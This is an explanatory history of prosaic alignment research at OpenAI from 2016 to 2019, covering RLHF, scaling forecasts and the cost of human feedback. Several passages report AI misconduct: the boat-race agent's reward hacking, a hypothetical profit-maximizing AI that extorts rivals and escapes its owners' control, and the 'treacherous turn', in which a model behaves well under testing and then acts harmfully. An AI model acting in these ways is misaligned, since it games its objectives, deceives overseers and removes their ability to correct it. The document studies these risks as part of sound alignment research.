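# Prosaic alignment and the bet of OpenAI's early safety researchers on human feedback for language models

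## OpenAI's safety researchers in 2016 to 2019 and what they bet on

Prosaic alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want, assuming that engineers will build those systems by scaling up methods they already know. The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, who was still a doctoral student in learning theory in 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" for AI at or above human level that involves no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Over the next three years, a small group of safety researchers at OpenAI built a research programme on the assumption that AI would develop this way. They were concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. They trained AI systems on human judgements, and they moved this work to written language while OpenAI was still best known for AI that played a video game and controlled a robot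 hand.

### The lab and its methods

In June 2016, OpenAI's leaders published plans to build a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language and ask when they were unclear, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games (OpenAI, 2016). They chose these projects partly because they hoped to find general learning algorithms along the way. They wrote that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal."

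All three projects relied on neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Training means repeatedly making small changes to the parameters to bring the output closer to what the trainer asked for. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these operations.

The lab mostly used reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, for games and robots. *Part 1* of Spinning Up in Deep RL, a course OpenAI released in November 2018, describes the basic loop. An agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the current state. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, written π. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to raise J(π), the total reward the policy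 collects on average. Anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward has no effect on the parameters.

The lab's showpiece was OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. In April 2019 it won two games in a row against OG, the world champions. OpenAI had picked Dota because it looked too hard for existing algorithms, and had expected to need sophisticated new ones. Instead, OpenAI (2019) reported that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale." The winning version had used eight times as much computation as the one that lost to professionals in 2018, and had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself in ten months. This was evidence that known methods could do more than the researchers using them had expected. But a system can easily practice a game endlessly, and OpenAI conceded that so much experience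 can be impractical to collect outside a simulation.

The robotics team reused the same RL code. Since May 2017, the team had been trying to get a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, and it did all the training in simulation. By October 2019, the physical hand succeeded 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest starting positions, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019).

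OpenAI's language work was smaller in scale. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Repeatedly choosing one and adding it to the text produces writing. In June 2018 OpenAI described a language model, later known as GPT, that it had trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned only to predict the text of a few thousand books, without labels. In fine-tuning, it trained briefly on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as answering comprehension questions. The pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors. That was 0.96 petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI used for computation, whereas OpenAI Five had used 800 by the time it beat OG.

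A language model fits the vocabulary of RL surprisingly well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated a pretrained model as an existing policy. The input text is the observation, the continuation is the action, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each continuation. RL can start from this policy and improve it. But a summary of a news article doesn't come with a score as a game of Dota does, so someone has to supply the reward.

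### The alignment problem and the boat race

Christiano told the interviewer Daniel Filan that an AI system is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do." This definition covers a system's aims but not its skill, so a very capable system can be badly misaligned.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei gave a small example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* in December 2016. The lab had trained an RL agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that scoring well would mean finishing the race.

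Instead of finishing the race, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The learning algorithm had correctly raised the score it was given, but that score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

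Awarding points for progress could fix this particular game. Clark and Amodei's broader concern was that designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they use a proxy that is easy to measure. They suggested that an agent could instead imitate human players, infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, or learn from people who watch its attempts and rate them. They thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling, but they did not test the idea on the boat.

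None of this matters much in a video game, but Christiano told Filan he was worried about a later world in which machines do almost all the important intellectual work. He compared it to having ten bad employees for every human being. They would be hard to fire, partly because nobody else could do the work as efficiently and partly because together they would be more powerful than the people trying to fire them.

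### The people and the four subteams

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, says he led alignment research there until 2021. The Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026. His first manager at OpenAI was Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had come from Google Brain, and OpenAI introduced him as a main co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine learning systems.

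Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017. He had previously worked on computational physics, software for Pixar (he has screen credits on Ratatouille and WALL•E) and a Google Brain project that applied neural networks to proving theorems, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Alec Radford was the lead author of the papers behind OpenAI's language models, including GPT-2, the 2019 successor to the first GPT. Most of the people discussed here worked on the 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences. Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon were its joint first authors, and they wrote it with Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Radford, Amodei, Christiano and Irving.

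Slides from a talk on 24 April 2019 show how the safety work was organised. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, drew the lab with three arms, Capability, Safety and Policy. Dota and robotics appear under Capability as "hero tasks", hard things to attempt for the sake of what one learns on the way. Natural language is there too, lower down, as a "key capability". The Safety arm had four subteams:

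- Reflection: how can an AI system learn what people want by asking them questions, and get answers that they would still endorse after thinking it over?
- Clarity: what is a neural network "really thinking" when it does a task? The plan was to look inside networks first, and later perhaps to train away or remove bad thoughts.
- Robustness: if the training objective is right, what can still go wrong? Irving's examples were accidents during training and inputs that trigger bad behaviour.
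- Foresight: how do neural networks change as they grow, and what does that imply about whether and when AGI might arrive?

The boat race falls under Reflection because the objective was wrong. Robustness deals with the problems that remain once the objective has been corrected. Foresight grew out of an observation that predates the team. According to Anthropic, which several of these researchers later founded, some of them noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and they made the idea precise in 2019.

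Irving led Reflection, the team that did most of the work on human feedback. He said the team took this approach because it wanted AI that was moral and honest and that accepted correction, and nobody had a satisfactory formal definition of any of these. The team would instead ask people many questions about what is good, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their answers, and then train the agent to score well with the reward model. This procedure is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

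Irving did not expect direct human feedback to be enough. One slide, headed "Direct human feedback might break for AGI", plots the reward a human would predict and the reward actually obtained against the strength of the AI. The two curves diverge past human level, because people can no longer tell good work from work that merely looks good. Irving proposed that AI systems help people supervise AI systems. In amplification, a person judges the answer to a hard question with the help of AI answers to easier subquestions. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which made the better case. Both schemes depend on how well real people judge, so OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists.

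### The bet as three claims

Taken together, the group's choices amount to a bet with three parts.

1. Powerful AI may come from deep learning at larger scale, without a fundamentally new idea about intelligence.
2. The place to start on alignment is training AI systems on human judgements, and later extending those judgements with help from AI.
3. Language is the domain in which to test this.

The first claim is about what might happen. In his 2016 essay, Christiano asked readers only to give prosaic AGI a reasonable chance. OpenAI had gone further by November 2018. The *Introduction* to its RL course stated a belief that deep learning, and deep RL in particular, "will play central roles in the development of powerful AI technology", and concluded that safety methods had to be compatible with deep learning. This position was quite different from OpenAI's June 2016 goals, though it still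 left room for new ideas alongside deep learning.

The second claim is about the order of work. It would be in doubt if researchers could not make the extensions work, or if the first step taught them nothing useful about the extensions. Showing that people misjudge very advanced systems would not be enough to refute it, because its supporters already expected the first step to fail at some level of capability.

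Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the third claim. People express complicated ideas about value in language, so language is the natural medium for telling a machine what they want. An AI system that helps people judge its own work must also be able to explain that work to them.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, as some people did. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought it probably infeasible to align prosaic AGI by any method, and wanted a much deeper understanding of intelligence before anyone built such a system. The first claim, if true, alarmed them, and the second did little to reassure them. Someone working on robots could accept the first two claims and see no need for the third, because OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes experiments in which the group taught simulated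 robots and Atari players from human comparisons without using language. And a company that wants a more helpful chatbot can adopt human feedback on language without having an opinion about where transformative AI will come from.

Accepting all three still left room for disagreement. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that he and Amodei had argued in 2018 or 2019 about what happens after training. Amodei thought that if you trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected some kind of break between human-level AI and superintelligence, with no data available from beyond it.

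### Timeline

- 19 November 2016: Christiano publishes his essay on aligning prosaic AGI.
- 21 December 2016: OpenAI publishes the boat-race example.
- May 2017: OpenAI's robotics team begins work on the Rubik's Cube hand.
- 13 June 2017: OpenAI, with DeepMind, publishes its method for learning from human comparisons.
- Mid-2017: Irving joins OpenAI; Christiano and Radford try human feedback on an early language model and decide not to scale it up.
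- June 2018: OpenAI presents the first GPT.
- 2018: Irving, Christiano and colleagues publish papers on debate and amplification.
- 15 April 2019: OpenAI announces the victory over the Dota 2 world champions.
- 24 April 2019: Irving presents the four safety subteams.
- September 2019: Ziegler and colleagues publish their experiments with human feedback on GPT-2.
- 15 October 2019: OpenAI shows the robot hand solving the cube.
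- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a much larger language model.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI (2020) announces Amodei's departure.
- End of January 2021: Christiano leaves OpenAI and goes on to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

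## The forecast that powerful AI would come from scaled deep learning

Christiano's November 2016 essay argued that prosaic AGI should probably be alignment researchers' largest focus. He only had to show that scaled-up deep learning might produce AGI, and that research done in advance would be worth a lot if it did. Amodei and Irving made stronger claims about how AI would develop.

### The argument of the 2016 essay

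Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI ruled out only fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. The builders would still learn which known approach works, fill in many details about designing and training large models, and collect experimental data.

Christiano put the chance of building such a system at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and thirty years of research had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data could do surprisingly well compared with methods that require understanding how to think. He also thought that someone asked in 1990 to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the same group of methods. This is weak evidence, because he imagined that forecaster after neural networks had begun to succeed. But his own estimate was not extreme for its time. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers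 in 2016, the combined answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI of any kind by 2025.

Christiano then considered what would happen if prosaic AGI arrived before anyone had made progress on alignment. Suppose someone used RL to train an autonomous company to maximize profit. It might beat human firms at making and selling cheap widgets, and also at influencing governments and extorting rivals. The shareholders could collect the profits as long as they controlled the company's computers and reward signal, and the law could restrain the company while it was weak. A much stronger company might escape both the shareholders' control and the law, and nobody knew how to make an RL system do what the shareholders wanted instead of increasing an easily calculated number.

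People could agree to use only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few cheats might quickly overtake everyone else. Christiano thought humanity would probably get through this, but with an unreasonably high chance of a terrible outcome.

One objection was that it was too early to align a machine that nobody had built. Christiano answered that a programmer in 2016 could already write code that might become superhuman with enough computing power and tuning, while nobody could write even a first draft of the code to align it. Building the machine would settle details such as the network's architecture and optimisation method, but the alignment proposals he knew of hardly depended on them.

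Even if they did depend on such details, he argued, researchers would lose only a limited amount by starting early. Suppose an unknown detail could turn out in several ways, each needing its own alignment method, and the most likely has probability p. A researcher who works on the method for that option has probability p of working on the right one, so an hour of this work is worth, on average, p hours of work done with the answer known. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p. If p is 1/4, for example, the speed-up is at most fourfold.

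A reader objected that the formula should use the least likely option, because a field that divides its effort among the options according to their probabilities gains most from knowing the answer when the answer is unlikely. Christiano replied that he had in mind the first extra unit of effort, which goes to the most likely option, and he accepted that an unlucky researcher could lose far more than the average. The formula also assumes that researchers can list the options. If AGI came from something nobody had thought of, p would be of little use to them. Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI excludes that case, so the bound depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

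His case for priority also depended on timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. He based this on diminishing returns, because if AI arrived late, many other people would have time to work on the problem and one early hour would add little. He also thought AI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came early.

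As an illustration, if early prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and a weight of ten, and everything else has a 90% chance and a weight of one, then early prosaic AGI carries 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 unit of value and everything else carries 0.9. Early prosaic AGI therefore accounts for about half the total value, despite being nine times less likely than the alternatives. With a weight of three, its share falls to 0.3 out of 1.2, or a quarter. Christiano called his tenfold figure a guess from simple rules of thumb, so a reader who doubts it also has reason to doubt how much priority follows from it.

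He expected some of the work to be useful even if the forecast failed. Whatever AGI people eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI and share the problems that came with them. He also thought researchers made better progress when they had a concrete model to work on, even if they were sure at least one big change was still to come. Some researchers thought prosaic AGI was impossible to align, which he considered too confident.

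### Amodei's blob and Irving's document

Amodei's version was bolder. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an internal document he had called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he summed it up as the view that clever new techniques don't matter very much. He recalled listing seven things that do:

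1. the amount of raw computation;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range;
4. how long the training lasts;
5. an objective that engineers can keep scaling up, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in RL;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable during training.

The objective could include a reward based on human judgement, so RLHF could be part of it. The document was not specifically about language models. At the time, people were scaling deep learning in areas such as robotics, Dota and Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played.

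Its date is uncertain. Amodei placed it in 2017 but also said that GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out when he wrote it. He may have been remembering Alec Radford's work on the model, which he dated to 2017 in the same conversation. He also recalled that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, published a similar argument, "The Bitter Lesson", a couple of years later. Sutton's essay came out in March 2019, so this recollection does not settle the date.

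Amodei had described how he came to this view in an earlier conversation, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. His first job in AI, at the Chinese company Baidu, was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He found that adding layers, data and training time improved results very consistently. At first he assumed this was specific to speech, but between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in one field after another, including Dota and robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample, but he thought it only lacked data.

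GPT-1 convinced Amodei that language models were promising. To predict the next word of a story, a model may have to work out a sum, or know where a character thinks an object is when someone moved it while she was out of the room. Radford had also shown that the same model could do quite different tasks after a little fine-tuning. But Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw scaling in 2019, he gave it about a 50% chance of leading to what he now calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

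Irving's claim was specifically about language. He told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 he promised Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI", which he wrote in early 2019. When Irving arrived at OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already designing alignment schemes in which AI systems broke problems into parts and reasoned about them in words. The researchers had worried that writing out the reasoning would be too slow for powerful AI to work this way.

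AlphaGo changed their minds. It combined neural networks, which quickly judged a position or suggested a move, with an explicit search through a tree of possible moves and replies. It played Go better than any other program or person. Irving said this gave the group "emotional licence" to design alignment methods around explicit reasoning.

The same idea suggested how to build the AI. Text on the internet contains many ways of reasoning, some good and some bad, and a model trained to predict that text learns both. RL could then strengthen the good ones, and Irving thought this might lead to AGI. His document therefore made a more specific forecast than Christiano's, and it would have been easier to prove wrong.

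### What happened between 2018 and 2026

Christiano had expected prosaic AGI to be trained mainly with reinforcement learning, but for the first few years most of the progress came from training models to predict text.

Researchers use the pretraining loss to measure how well a language model predicts text. For each word in a text, the model gives a probability q to the word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log q, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of eight means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between eight equally likely words.

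Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as engineers add computation, data and parameters. Each tenfold increase removes roughly the same proportion of the loss. If a tenfold increase in computation removed 10%, a hundredfold increase would leave 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the original loss. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, although nobody had a satisfying explanation for why it fell so smoothly.

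The abilities people care about were much harder to predict. A model can seem to learn addition suddenly, even though the probability it gives to the right answer may have risen from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it gets the sum right.

At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic first measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train. They forecast that the trends would continue for models costing up to $10 billion. This was a risky prediction, and by 2025 companies were spending enough to test much of that range.

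His predictions about the route to powerful AI were less accurate. After GPT-3, he thought language models had learned most of what they could from language, and that adding RL might be more efficient than making them larger. But larger models kept improving. In 2023 he said that if scaling stopped working, he would blame next-word prediction, because it rewards a model for getting the common words right, while a computer program may depend on a few rare ones. He thought the remedy would be some kind of RL.

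AI companies added RL on a large scale even though text prediction was still working. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Engineers train such models partly with verifiable rewards, which depend on results a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes the companies also rewarded models based on the models' criticism of their own work, though he was not at one of them at the time.

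This was very close to what Irving had described in 2019, but he had expected it sooner. He attributed part of the delay to tuning and part to the pretrained models, which could not correct their own mistakes well enough to reason for long. If a model never corrects itself and each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

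Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it possible to compare what the two stages of training contributed. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

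| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. For about two years, then, a large part of the improvement came from what engineers did after pretraining.

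The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, although almost three years separated them. It was reasonable in 2025 to say that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, but the stall did not last. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cited the figures as evidence that pretraining had not plateaued. At Anthropic the loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for a model it had not released by November 2026.

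OpenAI measured its losses on a small sample of its own code, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Mowshowitz mentioned a concern that a change in how the models split up text may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted this. These problems affect the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 less, because their losses are almost the same but their scores are far apart.

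Christiano was therefore wrong about the order of events, but his reason for expecting RL holds up better. He had written that other methods would need new ideas to go beyond human performance. Training a model only to predict human writing does not directly reward it for reasoning better than the people who wrote the text. RL provides that reward wherever someone can score the result.

By late 2026 these systems could do much of the work of improving AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that the skills involved were also becoming harder to measure. An outside analysis covered by AP (2026) in November found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Irving described current models as incredibly good at software engineering and very good at proving conjectures and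 finding counterexamples. He thought they still lagged on tasks that need intuition or loose planning, though probably not by years. He considered superintelligence within two or three years the most likely outcome.

Christiano's essay gave a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, if prosaic AGI was possible. That period runs from 2026 to 2036, so it has only just begun. The record so far makes "more than 10%" look much too cautious.

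### How much of the progress came from new ideas

According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in his article that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in the past few years. That makes the common summary of the forecast, "scale, without new ideas", hard to defend. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer might even stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above that figure.

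Kaplan's claim is about recent years. Over the whole period since 2018, the computation used in training has grown enormously. GPT-1 took 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10^19 operations. Even a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of Kaplan's figure, would have used about 120,000 times as much.

Better algorithms may have contributed about as much over that time. At CFR in 2025, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. If that rate had held for the eight years from 2018 to 2026, the total gain would be 4^8, or about 65,000-fold. This is a rough figure, because he was describing the rate at one moment. He also said that spending was growing about tenfold a year, faster than efficiency, whereas in Kaplan's account efficiency grew faster than spending.

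The contributions of better algorithms and larger scale are hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that are worthwhile only in large training runs. In its hypothetical example, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might save 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A researcher who tested the idea on a small model in 2018 could reasonably have dropped it. In such a case, it makes little sense to credit the later gain to the idea or the scale alone.

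Ideas also need computation to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling the researchers' effort without adding computers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling both doubles the speed. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli put the share below 50%, because he expected a company whose researchers work faster to buy more computers for their experiments. The exponents are assumptions, but Kaplan agreed that computation matters, and still called it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies use it for experiments, generating data and RL as well as for the main training run.

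All this is compatible with Christiano's definition, which allowed for any number of new architectures and training tricks. The largest change after his essay was probably the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model, which Google researchers published in June 2017. It made scaling work much better for text but did not provide a new theory of intelligence. The group also used much the same alignment procedure on GPT-2 as it had on game players and simulated robots. In that case at least, Christiano was right that alignment proposals depended only weakly on technical details.

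Reasoning models are a harder case. They combine a pretrained language model, RL and written-out reasoning, all of which were already familiar, and Irving had described the combination years before o1. It is therefore difficult to call them a fundamentally new idea, though engineers needed about five years to get the combination working.

Amodei's hypothesis holds up less well, at least if its claim that cleverness doesn't matter is taken literally. He could reply that most of the clever work has gone into items on his list, such as better data and better objectives. Pachocki took a similar view, writing that today's techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. But a list that includes data quality and the choice of objective covers most of what AI researchers do, so the hypothesis rules out very little. A better summary of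 the decade is that known methods achieved a great deal when combined with large amounts of computation and steady invention in how to use it.

### The objection that a learning algorithm is missing

The most serious current objection is that the companies are scaling the wrong thing. Patel put one form of it to Amodei in early 2026. He was paraphrasing Sutton, whom he had interviewed the year before, though he wasn't sure Sutton would accept the paraphrase. Sutton was unconvinced by language models, even though Amodei regards Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as basically the same hypothesis as his own. In Patel's version, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser, which a new employee picks up on the job. If engineers have to train each skill separately, the system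 probably lacks the algorithm that lets people learn.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes went further in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet, and that finding it would start a new paradigm in AI. He cited the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. He expected the new kind of AI to be far more powerful, to need much less computation, and to appear suddenly.

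Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, objects to relying on text because he thinks writing captures only a small part of what a child learns by watching and handling things. In his view, AI should learn to predict how the physical world behaves, in abstract terms instead of word by word, and use those predictions to plan. His alternative still uses deep learning, so if he is right, Irving would be wrong that language is enough, but Christiano's forecast could still be right.

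There is strong evidence that humans and machines learn differently in some way. Pretraining uses trillions of words, and a person who took in 30,000 words a day would need about 90,000 years to get through one trillion. Amodei accepted that this was a real puzzle but guessed that it didn't matter. Because a language model starts from random numbers, whereas a person is born with a brain shaped by evolution, he placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime of learning. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from a long document it is given.

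Patel asked why, in that case, companies were paying for environments that teach models to use Slack, the workplace messaging program. Amodei said the aim was not to cover every skill. GPT-1 had trained on a narrow range of books and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. He expected broader RL to improve generalisation in the same way.

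That answer is a prediction that people outside the companies cannot easily check. A company could help test it by leaving an entire occupation out of a model's RL training, then measuring how much instruction and practice the model needed to do the job well, compared with a capable human beginner. If the model needed about as much as the person, and each new generation needed less, Patel's objection would be much weaker. If every occupation still needed its own large supply of practice tasks, the objection would hold even if the models were extremely useful.

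Progress on tasks that no program can mark would provide another test. Amodei was 90% confident of reaching his country of geniuses within ten years, and his small remaining doubt about the method itself concerned tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He said he already saw skills carrying over from checkable tasks to others. Irving also expected skills to carry over, but complained to 80,000 Hours that he knew of no website that plotted the two kinds of progress side by side. If the gap between them stayed wide for years while companies kept adding computation and data, that would be good evidence that something was missing.

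Strong results from language models don't refute Byrnes's claim, because a better algorithm may exist whether or not the current one reaches human level first. Someone could confirm his view by building a system that matched the best models after seeing roughly as much of the world as a person does. Until then, the human brain shows that such learning is possible, but not that AI needs it to reach human level.

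## The case for training on human judgements, tested first in games

If powerful AI came from scaled-up deep learning, its builders would still have to choose a training objective, and the boat race had shown how badly an easy choice can turn out. Since 2015, Christiano had thought the simplest plausible strategy was to train models on human judgements. People, perhaps with help from other AI systems, would rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and engineers would train the model towards the actions rated highly.

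The obvious alternative was to write the goal down. Some researchers hoped to specify human values as a mathematical function, or to formally define narrower properties, such as accepting correction or having little effect on the rest of the world. Christiano's strategy needed no such definition and assumed little about the AI. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an early essay hosted on the website Arbital, he advised researchers to assume they could train systems to do well at tasks on which people can give feedback, but not to rely on strong assumptions about what goes on inside the system.

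### Starting with a method he expected to fail

Christiano expected simple versions of this strategy to run into difficulties, and thought they might prove unworkable. People are often bad at evaluating consequences. Someone who reads an AI's plan for reorganising a country's tax system may have no idea whether they would like the result. A model might also behave well throughout training and then do something harmful too quickly for anyone to correct it, which researchers call a treacherous turn. A person watching the good behaviour would struggle to judge how likely this was. Christiano did not know whether these problems would become fatal to the strategy before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research.

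He still wanted to build the simple version first, partly because the more ambitious schemes depended on it. Amplification and debate also train AI systems on expensive judgements, so nobody could test them until the basic method worked at a reasonable cost. A working version would give researchers a baseline for comparing these schemes.

Christiano's second reason was that predicted failures are hard to study and hard to interest anyone in. Machine learning researchers had little reason to worry about how human feedback might fail until someone had got it to work. He thought the arguments about such failures were reasonable but weak as evidence, and that people would learn more from a real system. He also thought a lot of earlier alignment research dealt with problems that human feedback would already solve, or that mattered only if human feedback needed impossible amounts of data. Finding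 out whether it needed that much data would help researchers decide what to work on.

In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano described most machine learning work as building a very simple version, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it, scaling it up and looking again. He considered RLHF a natural step that other people would probably have taken at some point.

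This routine works best for failures that show up early and do little damage. A treacherous turn is harder to handle this way because the model behaves well while people are testing it. Christiano later wrote that whether such deception would emerge despite simple countermeasures was a completely open empirical question, and that the existing arguments made it plausible but didn't justify 90% confidence. He also conceded that if the whole approach could not work, most of the benefits of the first step would disappear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often dismissed plans of this kind as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano answered that engineers can build complicated things in small steps, and that some of the plans Yudkowsky rejected were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters.

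### Why human judgement looked too expensive

Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it would cost too much to train AI on human evaluations, and so did many alignment researchers.

Christiano explained the problem in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, another early essay. Once people have labelled a collection of photographs, researchers can use the labels to train any number of image classifiers. Judgements of a model's outputs are much less reusable, because a different model produces different outputs and even the same model's outputs change as it learns. People therefore have to keep judging throughout training.

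His example was a system that answers questions. Training it to reproduce answers written by people would be easier, but would give no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. The system also wouldn't learn to admit when it doesn't know some piece of common sense, since the people writing the examples do know it, and it wouldn't learn to give better answers than they can. Having people rate the system's own answers would avoid these problems, but would take a great deal of their time.

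In the Atari experiments that OpenAI later ran, one agent trained for 50 million steps at 15 steps per second of play, or about 930 hours. Paying one person the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to watch all of it once would cost about $6,700, and researchers usually have to run an experiment many times.

In the essay, Christiano suggested training a second system, an evaluator, to predict people's ratings. The evaluator could then train the question-answering system, and both could keep learning in parallel. People would need to rate only a sample of the answers. He called this very straightforward in a sense, but suspected that getting it to work well would be challenging and informative.

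When he started full-time at OpenAI, he considered trying the idea with simulated feedback, in which a program judges the agent by a fixed rule. That would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei persuaded him that using real people straight away would be more compelling. Unlike a program, people get bored, press the wrong key or misunderstand the task, so sceptics could have doubted that a success with simulated feedback would carry over to human feedback.

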